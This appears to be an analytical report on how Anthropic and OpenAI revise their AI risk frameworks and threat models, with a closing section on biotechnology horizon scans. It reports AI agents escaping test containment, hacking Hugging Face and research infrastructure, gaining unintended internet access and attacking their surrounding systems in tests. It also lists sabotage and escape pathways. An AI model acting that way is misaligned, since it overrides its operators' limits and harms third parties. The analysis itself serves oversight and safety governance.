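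The off-cycle rules, like the EU code's exception for unchanged models, depend only on the company's own models, so changes elsewhere might not be covered until the next Risk Report.

A report may be out of date even if it is published on time, because since version 3.4 Anthropic can set the coverage date up to 30 days before publication. It used all 30 days for the report published on 14 August 2026, which covered events up to 15 July. If the next report comes out six months later, the information in the latest regular report will be seven months old by then. Mowshowitz thought that a one-month lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like "quite a while".

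Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) between its first two Risk Reports, on 7 April, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The update set out a threat model and specific pathways to harm for that model alone. Mowshowitz considered Mythos Preview several release cycles ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. Without the update, readers would have waited until August for a comparable account of the new model.

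### What a risk report covers

In every Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how it chooses its threat models, describe each one, and give the evidence about its AI models' abilities and behaviour. It must also assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, state whether it believes it has crossed any thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the risk.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered four threat models: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. Anthropic considered severe harm from sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed the models' work. It considered such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. Because these conditions concern how people use the models, a later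 reviewer can check whether the company has moved from the first to the second.

Each report must also discuss notable changes in Anthropic's safeguards, changes to its safety goals and any goals it missed. Anthropic must explain how it decided to use new models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable given new information. Few other review rules in the industry require a company to judge its own past decisions in this way.

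Periodic reviews can uncover mistakes as well as outdated assumptions. In February, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, among its protections against biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that these classifiers had not run on a large body of contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February description was therefore incomplete when Anthropic wrote it. More frequent reviews might have revealed the gap sooner, but only if someone had checked where the classifiers were running.

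The backward-looking rules don't mention changes to the threat models themselves, even though the sabotage threat model changed between the two reports. In February, Anthropic included harm that AI models might cause through "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By August it had renamed the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and Mowshowitz reported that the renamed category explicitly excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes. The eight pathways to harm, which include hiding flaws in code, corrupting the training data of future models and escaping from the company's control, stayed much the same.

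The narrower definition makes the analysis clearer, because preventing a model from pursuing harmful aims is a different task from preventing accidents. But a model can cause the same damage by accident. Mowshowitz argued that recent incidents at OpenAI had involved mostly incidental harm, including damage to the training process, and that Anthropic therefore needed the broader threat model. Someone who read only the August report could easily miss that an earlier version had covered accidental harm.

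Anthropic also argued in August that its threat modelling was "sufficient", and that low risk along the eight pathways therefore supported a conclusion of low risk overall. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that a company that prepares a defence for each item on its own list learns little about dangers it failed to list. The list would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had designed its defences without knowing which pathways it would later check.

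He also questioned whether Anthropic would notice a problem. Its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only after events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In a later system card, it attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

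### External review

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a risk report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of that report omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

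For a full review, Anthropic shares the report with reviewers within a week of sending it to its board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information.

Anthropic has also invited reviews that its policy did not require. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the February report's section on automated research. It drew on a version with five passages missing from the public one and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated. Outside questions can therefore lead to a correction before the next scheduled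 report.

The reviews of the August report each took more than two months. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published their findings 67 days after the report. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 83 days after the report, when the situation it assessed was almost four months old.

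METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review drew on much wider access to internal data, which METR also used for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the argument on trust.

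### The novel weapons threshold

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Its February report had described the threat as "moderately resourced" actors, including teams with expert help, creating weapons capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help actors with substantial resources to create such weapons. It rated the risk as low but with substantial uncertainty.

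To meet the revised threshold, a model must be able to replace the scarce human expertise that Anthropic regards as the main barrier to developing such weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. In footnotes, Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and uses the best AI models of 2023 as the point of comparison.

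| Part of the threat model | February report | Threshold after the May revision |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Moderately resourced, possibly with expert help | A well-resourced team with recent PhDs |
| Steps | Create or obtain a novel weapon and deploy it | The whole process, from design and testing to dissemination |
| Help from AI | Not limited to one kind | Replaces a scarce leading specialist |
| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

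These changes both widen and narrow the threshold. Lowering the minimum harm brings more weapons within it, but requiring a model to replace a leading specialist excludes some forms of help, such as making many ordinary scientists faster or solving one especially difficult step.

Anthropic explained in its changelog that it wanted the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". This is a sensible aim, because a phrase like "moderately resourced" is too vague to help testers much, while a named kind of expertise suggests comparing a team that has the model with a team that has a specialist. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists this change in a section on changes to the policy since February.

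Mowshowitz thought the new wording described a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that route. The threshold also rests on the assumption that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier", which could stop being true. A specialised design tool might make expertise less important and leave laboratory work or materials as the main obstacle. A model that helped with those obstacles could then add a great deal of risk without replacing any specialist. Anthropic would need to check whether expertise is still the main barrier, as well as checking its models.

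Anthropic made the change seven weeks after announcing Mythos Preview and shortly before releasing Mythos 5. The timing gives some reason for suspicion, but the dates alone can't establish a motive, since new models could equally have prompted staff to examine a vague definition more closely.

### Who should be able to move a threshold

Such policies were originally meant to commit a developer in advance to taking a specific action if a model reached a certain ability. A developer that can rewrite the condition as its models approach it can avoid the action. Mowshowitz expects leading companies to do so whenever a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless. He wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because "that is what commitments are for". Companies rushing to release a product will easily find reasons why their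 case is different.

Companies also have reason to revise inaccurate thresholds, since these protect no one. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards if a model showed early signs of being able to replicate and adapt on its own. By October 2024, the company had concluded that these abilities did not justify stronger safeguards at the levels it had in mind. Keeping the rule would have directed security work towards a danger that Anthropic no longer believed in. Mowshowitz accepts part of this argument, noting that if companies could never relax a rule, they would have to avoid strict rules from the start. He would allow changes based on good evidence but hold them to a much higher standard, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

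An earlier revision shows how hard it is to judge a company's reasons. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. It reasoned that the relevant biological threat required many people to gain access to an unguarded model, and that a widely shared method of evading its safeguards was more likely to give them that access than theft by an employee. That argument would have been just as good a year earlier, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first deployed models with its stronger biological safeguards, when a less demanding security standard was most useful to it.

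The strongest evidence for both sides is the threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI tools that make AI progress much faster. In April 2026, Anthropic revised the definition to clarify that the rate of progress had to double, not merely the productivity of researchers. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if the overall rate of progress stayed constant or fell, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Each change ruled out a reading under which Anthropic would have reached the threshold sooner.

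Both changes also have a good rationale. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, because researchers also need computing power. And if other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up, AI may not cause the runaway acceleration that Anthropic fears. In the July changelog, Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

By August, small differences in the definition mattered. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from its later assessment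 that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Anthropic then declared the threshold met. Zinner reported that the company, in a 10 November amendment to its stock-market prospectus, based this decision on forecasts for later models and the overall pace of its work, not on measurements of existing models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers acceleration that Anthropic either observes or expects. Zinner pointed out that waiting for benchmark results could make a safety decision lag behind the research it was supposed to govern. Eight days before the amendment, Anthropic had disclosed in the same prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

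This declaration suggests that Anthropic did not revise the threshold only to avoid reaching it. But the company also has less reason to rewrite a threshold than it once did, because crossing one doesn't oblige it to stop. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under version 3, its plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive monitoring of AI development and externally reviewed risk reports. It does not commit to following, on its own, the stricter recommendations it makes for the whole industry.

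The declaration also left unclear whether external review is now compulsory. Anthropic requires it for reports covering a model that crosses the threshold, but the November decision concerned the company's general pace. In the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic still judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The company could therefore argue that the requirement doesn't yet apply, even though its plans for the threshold include external review.

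Anthropic's procedure for changing the policy offers limited protection against self-serving revisions. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text and a changelog by the day the change takes effect, so critics may have no chance to object beforehand. A notice period would help. Anthropic could also assess the next model against both the old and new wording to show whether a revision had changed the result.

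## OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework after an incident

An accident can also force a company to revise its threat models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks it tracks and what it does when a model becomes capable of causing them. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025, though no incident had forced that revision.

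### How OpenAI chose which risks to track

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covered four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI described these as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and acknowledged that the list was almost certainly incomplete. The framework set no formal criteria for adding a risk. It rated each category on a four-level scale from low to critical. OpenAI would release only models rated medium or below in every category after safeguards, and would further develop only those rated high or below.

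In the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company introduced five criteria. It tracks a capability if the risk is:

- plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable, meaning that tests can closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
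- net new, meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or that no feasible measure can prevent it from following.

A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category, with a threat model, regular tests and two thresholds, High and Critical. A capability that doesn't meet all five but could still contribute to severe harm becomes a Research Category. OpenAI then works on both a threat model and tests for it, but sets no thresholds.

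| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked | Research |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, within model autonomy | Tracked |
| Long-range autonomy; autonomous replication | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research |
| Undermining safeguards; sandbagging (underperforming in tests) | No separate category | Research |
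| Persuasion | Tracked | Dropped |

Persuasion was the only category that OpenAI removed entirely. In 2023 it had planned to rate a model high if its content was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", because such a model could dramatically affect elections. By 2025 it thought that many of these problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The 2023 definition counted severe harm to "many individuals", but the 2025 definition requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so a manipulated election could do great damage without meeting it. OpenAI kept its ban on political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations, and in May 2026 it took up manipulation again in its Frontier Governance Framework.

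OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to the research list mainly because it could not study them properly. It explained that nobody can fully examine nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

Requiring a risk to be measurable keeps the thresholds testable, but it may leave a serious risk without a threshold only because nobody has built a good test for it. Two of the Research Categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, were in this position. The first is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The second is acting against the controls placed on a model. The July 2026 incident looked much like a combination of the two.

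The 2025 revision also made one threshold easier to reach. Under the 2023 version, a model could count as Critical in cybersecurity by developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any evidence could have established. The 2025 version changed this to such attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a developer can test by trying the model on some well-protected systems. OpenAI applied this wording in 2026.

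### Looking for unknown risks

The first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) gave the Preparedness team the job of monitoring "unknown unknowns", or risks that nobody had listed, and sending a monthly report to the company's leaders, its board and its internal Safety Advisory Group. Any team could propose a change to the framework by submitting new wording and the evidence for and against it. The framework also called for safety drills at least once a year, and for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. At the ninefold yearly growth that Anthropic used as an illustration, effective compute doubles about every 3.8 months.

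Most of this is missing from the second version. OpenAI instead described a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and the U.S. government. It promised to review Tracked Categories periodically or when it learned something significant, and to review the whole framework at least once a year. It kept a fast track for urgent risks but gave drills less priority than continuous attacks on its own safeguards. It also dropped the compute trigger, with good reason, because it had observed that advances in reasoning could now unlock new abilities without as much training. Under the second version, OpenAI mainly tests models when it deploys them, including some agents that only its staff use. It also tests a model during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage.

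OpenAI also expected to learn about unknown risks from its users. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI argued that people sitting in a room would never think of some risks, and that the company would discover these by releasing models carefully and watching what people did with them. This works for risks that users create, but the surprise of July 2026 came from models that no member of the public had used.

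### What happened in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. A yearly review of the framework was due by 15 April. The company's posts in August and September still used the 2025 wording of the cybersecurity threshold, so if OpenAI carried out the review, it left that threshold unchanged.

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them in July, during internal tests of cyber capabilities with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately suspended the research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could safely resume.

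On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before. Astra was not involved in the July incident. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations.

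On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had already paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The release to selected customers followed two days later.

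OpenAI was still preparing the new framework in late September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

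OpenAI described its new safeguards on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The main measures, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), were:

- a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release;
- training without live internet access, inside barriers that teams of OpenAI's own models try to break;
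- monitoring of all activity by the most capable research models, with an automatic pause if one reaches the internet;
- a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had introduced a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring on site.

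None of these documents is a new Preparedness Framework, and neither is any of the posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page between 7 October and 9 November. In mid-November OpenAI was still using the same three Tracked Categories and the same thresholds for its GPT-6.2 models. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI rated both Astra and Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra as High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI had changed its practices within weeks of the incident, but the April 2025 version of the framework appears to have still been in force at the start of December 2026, more than three months after the company promised to revise it.

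### The assumptions that failed

The first outdated assumption concerned when in a model's life the risk arises. Under the 2025 framework, a model rated High needed security controls during development, but it needed safeguards against misuse only before external release. Only models rated Critical needed full safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. In September, it added that a model could cause severe cyber harm without any malicious user, and that this applied to development as well as release.

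OpenAI had also assumed it could focus its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous: its largest reinforcement learning runs and staff use of its best models. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model used tools. By 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and for every use of Astra with tools.

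A third assumption was that isolation could be enough. The 2025 framework let OpenAI address the danger from a misaligned model by establishing "one or more" of five claims, one of which was that restricted permissions and system design left the model unable to cause harm. The November measures combine isolation with monitoring and a way to halt the model, because the incident showed that isolation alone could not contain the most capable models.

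Finally, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra reached that level first.

### Which method could have noticed sooner

In its August and September posts, OpenAI explains what it changed, but not whether another method could have prompted the changes earlier. The dates and the framework's wording allow a rough judgement on that.

| Assumption | Scheduled review | Capability trigger | Scan |
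|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk arises mainly at release | Possibly, in April 2026 | Yes, if the first High cyber rating had reopened the question | Yes, from January 2025 |
| Monitoring the most dangerous work is enough | Yes, with a full list of tests and training runs | Only for models above the trigger | Unlikely, because the gap was internal |
| Isolation can be enough | Only if the review included new tests of the barriers | Yes, because barriers weaken relative to stronger models | Unlikely to settle it, because barriers differ between companies |
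| There will be time to revise before Critical | Yes, in April 2026 | Yes, from February 2026 | Partly, through other companies' results |

A horizon scan could have flagged the first assumption earliest. In January 2025, 18 months before the incident, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that AI agents used inside a company could sabotage research or steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that such risks could arise even during training. METR pointed out that testing a model before release does not catch these risks.

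OpenAI had taken in part of this warning by April 2025. It wrote in the framework's cybersecurity entry that models able to bypass isolation or monitoring could compromise its ability to track every other risk, and it required safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of models rated High. A scan in 2026 would therefore have found an idea that was already in the document, but nobody seems to have asked whether a large cyber test, run with reduced safeguards, should count as a deployment. A review in April 2026 could have raised that question, two months after the first High rating made it urgent. The separate 12-month assessment in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, was too new to help.

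Outside advisers might not have raised the question either, if they were concentrating on human attackers. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* (December 2025) announced an advisory council and joint threat modelling with other developers. The council's stated task was to advise on the boundary between useful capability and misuse, and the joint work dealt with how people could weaponise AI capabilities.

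An ordinary internal review would have tested the second assumption better than any literature search. OpenAI could have listed every type of run in which a model used tools and marked the ones that nobody monitored. For the third assumption, OpenAI's 2025 framework already suggested a suitable method, "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past simplified versions of the company's security controls. Repeating these for each stronger model would have shown when isolation was becoming unreliable, provided that the tests themselves were well contained.

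Linking the two thresholds would have been enough to address the fourth assumption. OpenAI rated a model High in February and could not rule out Critical in August. If the first High rating had triggered work on the Critical standard, OpenAI would have had six months for that work. Mowshowitz described the general problem in 2023 in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, arguing that a developer who stops at Critical has by definition already created a model with critical risk. He suggested stopping earlier, when further development could plausibly bring a model to Critical.

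### Whether the framework worked

On the favourable reading, OpenAI used its framework as intended. It had defined a dangerous level of ability in advance, found that a model might have reached it, and accepted delays. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the slowdown. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI also acted on suspicion, and began restricting work on Astra 25 days before it announced that the model had definitely met the threshold.

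By contrast, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims. The trade publication eWeek, in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), treated the August announcement as an admission that the rulebook was outdated.

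The two readings rest on different models. The threshold led OpenAI to act on Astra, which had nothing to do with the incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical, so the requirement for full safeguards during development did not apply to them. The framework therefore gave a useful warning about Astra, but its threat model missed the danger from models that were already running. That failure is better evidence of whether OpenAI had kept its threat models current than the warning about Astra is.

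Even the success in slowing Astra is hard to credit to the framework alone. By 7 August, OpenAI had spent weeks tightening its research systems because of the Hugging Face incident. After such an incident, it might have slowed Astra even without a written threshold. It might also have argued for longer about whether the threshold applied if the incident had not happened.

It is also unclear how strictly OpenAI followed its own rule. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI should halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. It paused some work on Astra and continued the rest under new controls. This was consistent with the rule if the controls announced in August counted as the required safeguards standard. But OpenAI wrote that standard itself, under pressure, with a valuable model at stake. If it had written the standard in February, outsiders could have compared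 its conduct with a text that predated Astra's results.

### Learning from an incident

An incident can persuade a company to accept precautions more readily than a forecast can. A busy manager could reasonably have judged the possibilities in METR's warning to be remote. After July, OpenAI accepted long research delays, as well as monitoring that it estimated would add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models covered. A risk team would probably have struggled to get approval for these measures on the basis of an essay alone.

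OpenAI also used the incident to build better tests. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and built simulations in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI also concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If this is right, the company already had adequate defences, but its threat model had led it to use them in the wrong place.

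OpenAI had new monitoring rules by mid-August and had run the new tests by 1 September, within about two months of the incident. This was faster than in the earlier example, where deciding, revising and rebuilding tests took six months. Under the August rules, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging suspicious activity, and should pause the work if they cannot clear the most serious alerts within another 30 minutes. According to California's complaint, the July attack lasted about two and a half days.

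This quick response came only after the harm, much of which fell on another company. If the assumption about internal testing became false when OpenAI's models reached High cyber capability in February, it went uncorrected for about five months. For some threats, waiting for an incident would be indefensible. Cyberattacks range from minor to catastrophic, so a developer may be warned by a less severe one, but the first successful attack with an AI-designed pathogen might be catastrophic. OpenAI recognised in 2025 that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards before they first occur.

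Revision after an incident also tends to prepare a company for a repeat of it. The August and November measures deal largely with isolation, internet access, monitoring and ways to stop a model. They would do little for the developer in the January example, whose assistant helps novices through an ordinary chat window while suppliers quietly stop screening orders. The new test has the same limitation. Astra's perfect result came in conditions modelled on the July incident, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of temptation. Some parts of OpenAI's response are broader. The safety reviews between stages and the outside assessors could identify risks unrelated to Hugging Face, and the documentation OpenAI wants before each training run would cover misalignment in general.

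Near misses provide much of the same evidence as incidents, with less harm. The EU code already treats a near miss as a reason to update a Model Report early. If California's account is accurate, OpenAI had such evidence in the weeks before the attack and did not act on it. In September its monitors caught a research model with limited internet access, and this time the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days while it investigated.

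## Horizon scans of biotechnology and an index of biological AI tools

Because the first biological incident could be catastrophic, people who work on biological threats try to spot relevant changes before anyone exploits them. Some convene expert panels to search all of biotechnology for little-noticed developments. Others keep inventories of biological AI tools (specialised models for tasks such as designing proteins or genomes) and rate their potential for misuse.

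### How a panel selects its issues

Two scans of bioengineering in the journal *eLife* show the procedure in detail. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) drew on 27 specialists from the UK and the US. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise with 38 people from six continents, half of them new. Both used a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts give their judgements privately, hear one another's reasons and then judge again.

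Each participant first submitted two to five issues. Broad topics such as "regulation of bioengineering" tend to outscore the dozens of narrower issues they contain, but are too vague to act on. Wintle and colleagues therefore sent everyone an example written at five levels of detail and asked for issues at about the middle level.

After merging duplicates and removing names, the organisers sent the list back to participants. They gave each issue a single suitability score out of 1,000, which combined plausibility, novelty and impact on society, and noted whether they had heard of the issue before.

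People use such a scale differently, so the organisers converted each score x into z = (x − m)/s, where m is the average of that participant's scores and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread. Suppose two participants both average 500, but one has a standard deviation of 50 and the other 250. A score of 600 from the first gives z = 2, while 750 from the second gives z = 1. The 600 is the stronger endorsement because the first participant rarely scores an issue so far from their average. The organisers averaged the z-scores for each issue and kept roughly the top half.

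| Stage | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 38, of whom 25 attended the workshop |
| Issues after merging duplicates | 70 | 83 |
| Shortlist | 34 | 41 |
| Final list | 20 | 20 |
| Workshop | November 2016 | October 2019 |
| Publication | November 2017 | May 2020 |

Before the workshop, at least two participants, whom Kemp and colleagues called "cynics", researched each shortlisted issue. In the 2020 workshop, the group discussed each issue for about ten minutes, and the person who had proposed it had to stay silent until three others had spoken. Everyone then anonymously scored the issue again. The organisers did not seek agreement, since pressure to agree can distort individual judgements.

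Kemp and colleagues also appointed devil's advocates without telling the rest of the group. Two proposed more speculative issues at the start, and two others argued against the prevailing view at the workshop. Four of the nine speculative proposals (44 per cent) reached the final list, compared with 22 per cent of the other 74 candidates. However, an average of 68 per cent of participants had already heard of the speculative proposals, only slightly below the 70 per cent for all issues.

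Eleven of the final 20 issues on the 2020 list had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round of scoring, as had four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues took this as a sign that discussion had changed people's views. It may have, but if the second-round ranking had been unrelated to the first, about ten of the final 20 would still have come from the bottom 21 of the 41 shortlisted issues (20 × 21/41 = 10.2). The first-round scores were therefore almost no help in predicting which shortlisted issues would make the final 20, yet the same scores had already eliminated half the candidates. Some of the change may also reflect who voted, because 13 of the original participants missed the workshop.

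A scan meant to catch threats needs some protection against losing a good candidate this early. In 2017, participants could rescue issues about to drop out, and they rescued two.

### What the panels foresaw about AI

In 2017, Wintle and colleagues listed the "rise of automated tools for biological design, test and optimisation" among the issues most relevant in five to ten years. They expected AI software to design and analyse experiments that technicians or robots would carry out, which would reduce the need for specialist skills. This was a good forecast. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes a collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

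But the 2017 entry dealt mainly with economic benefits, such as faster product development and opportunities for countries with less advanced biotechnology. The only difficulty it raised was that regulators would face more applications, and more complex ones. A threat modeller would have had to work out alone that tools requiring less skill might also help a malicious novice.

Kemp and colleagues came closer to a threat model in 2020. In one entry, they expected that within five years machine learning would make it much easier to design proteins for a chosen function, and warned that the risk of deliberate misuse would grow with the field. In another, they discussed "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers and may not ask what an experiment is for. They did not consider, in either entry, a general-purpose AI system that could use protein-design software on a customer's behalf.

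Automated design did not return as a separate issue in 2020, although robotics reappeared in the entry on cloud labs. The organisers had asked for issues that were not "already well known". That criterion suits a panel that wants to alert people to something new, but a threat model often goes out of date because a well-known development finally starts to work. In the January example, nobody would have been surprised that assistants would one day read photographs, but the developer needed to know when they had started to do so.

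A threat modeller also cannot simply compare the two lists to see what changed in the world. Between the scans, the organisers broadened their definition of bioengineering and replaced half the panel, and Kemp and colleagues thought both changes had contributed to the differences. The single suitability score is also a problem, because a likely nuisance and an unlikely catastrophe can receive the same score. Kemp and colleagues considered scoring plausibility, novelty and impact separately but decided against it, partly to keep the scan comparable with the previous one.

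### What a hit rate leaves out

The best evidence on accuracy comes from nature conservation, where researchers have run a global scan every year since 2009. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) traced the 15 topics in the first scan through scientific papers and news reports. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had attracted widespread attention and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. Counting the first two groups as successes gives 11 out of 15, or 73 per cent. Kemp and colleagues cite a similar result from a long-running Delphi exercise on health care, which was accurate on 14 of 18 issues.

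These figures are encouraging, but they cover only the topics the panels listed, so they don't show how many important developments the panels missed. A panel that named 11 developments that transformed conservation over the decade would have caught most of them if there were 15, but fewer than one in five if there were 60. The review also didn't cover the candidates the panels rejected, so it can't show whether the listed topics were more likely to grow in importance. If three-quarters of the rejected candidates did too, the scoring and discussion didn't improve the selection.

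Sutherland and colleagues were also assessing their own scan, and had to decide what counted as a moderate effect. Attention in papers and the news is an imperfect measure, because a well-publicised scan can create some of that attention. A warning that leads people to prevent a problem may also later look like a false alarm.

For severe threats, a high hit rate may even be a bad sign, because a panel could protect its record by leaving out unlikely threats. A developer can reasonably investigate ten possible routes to a catastrophe and find that nine lead nowhere, since missing the tenth could be disastrous.

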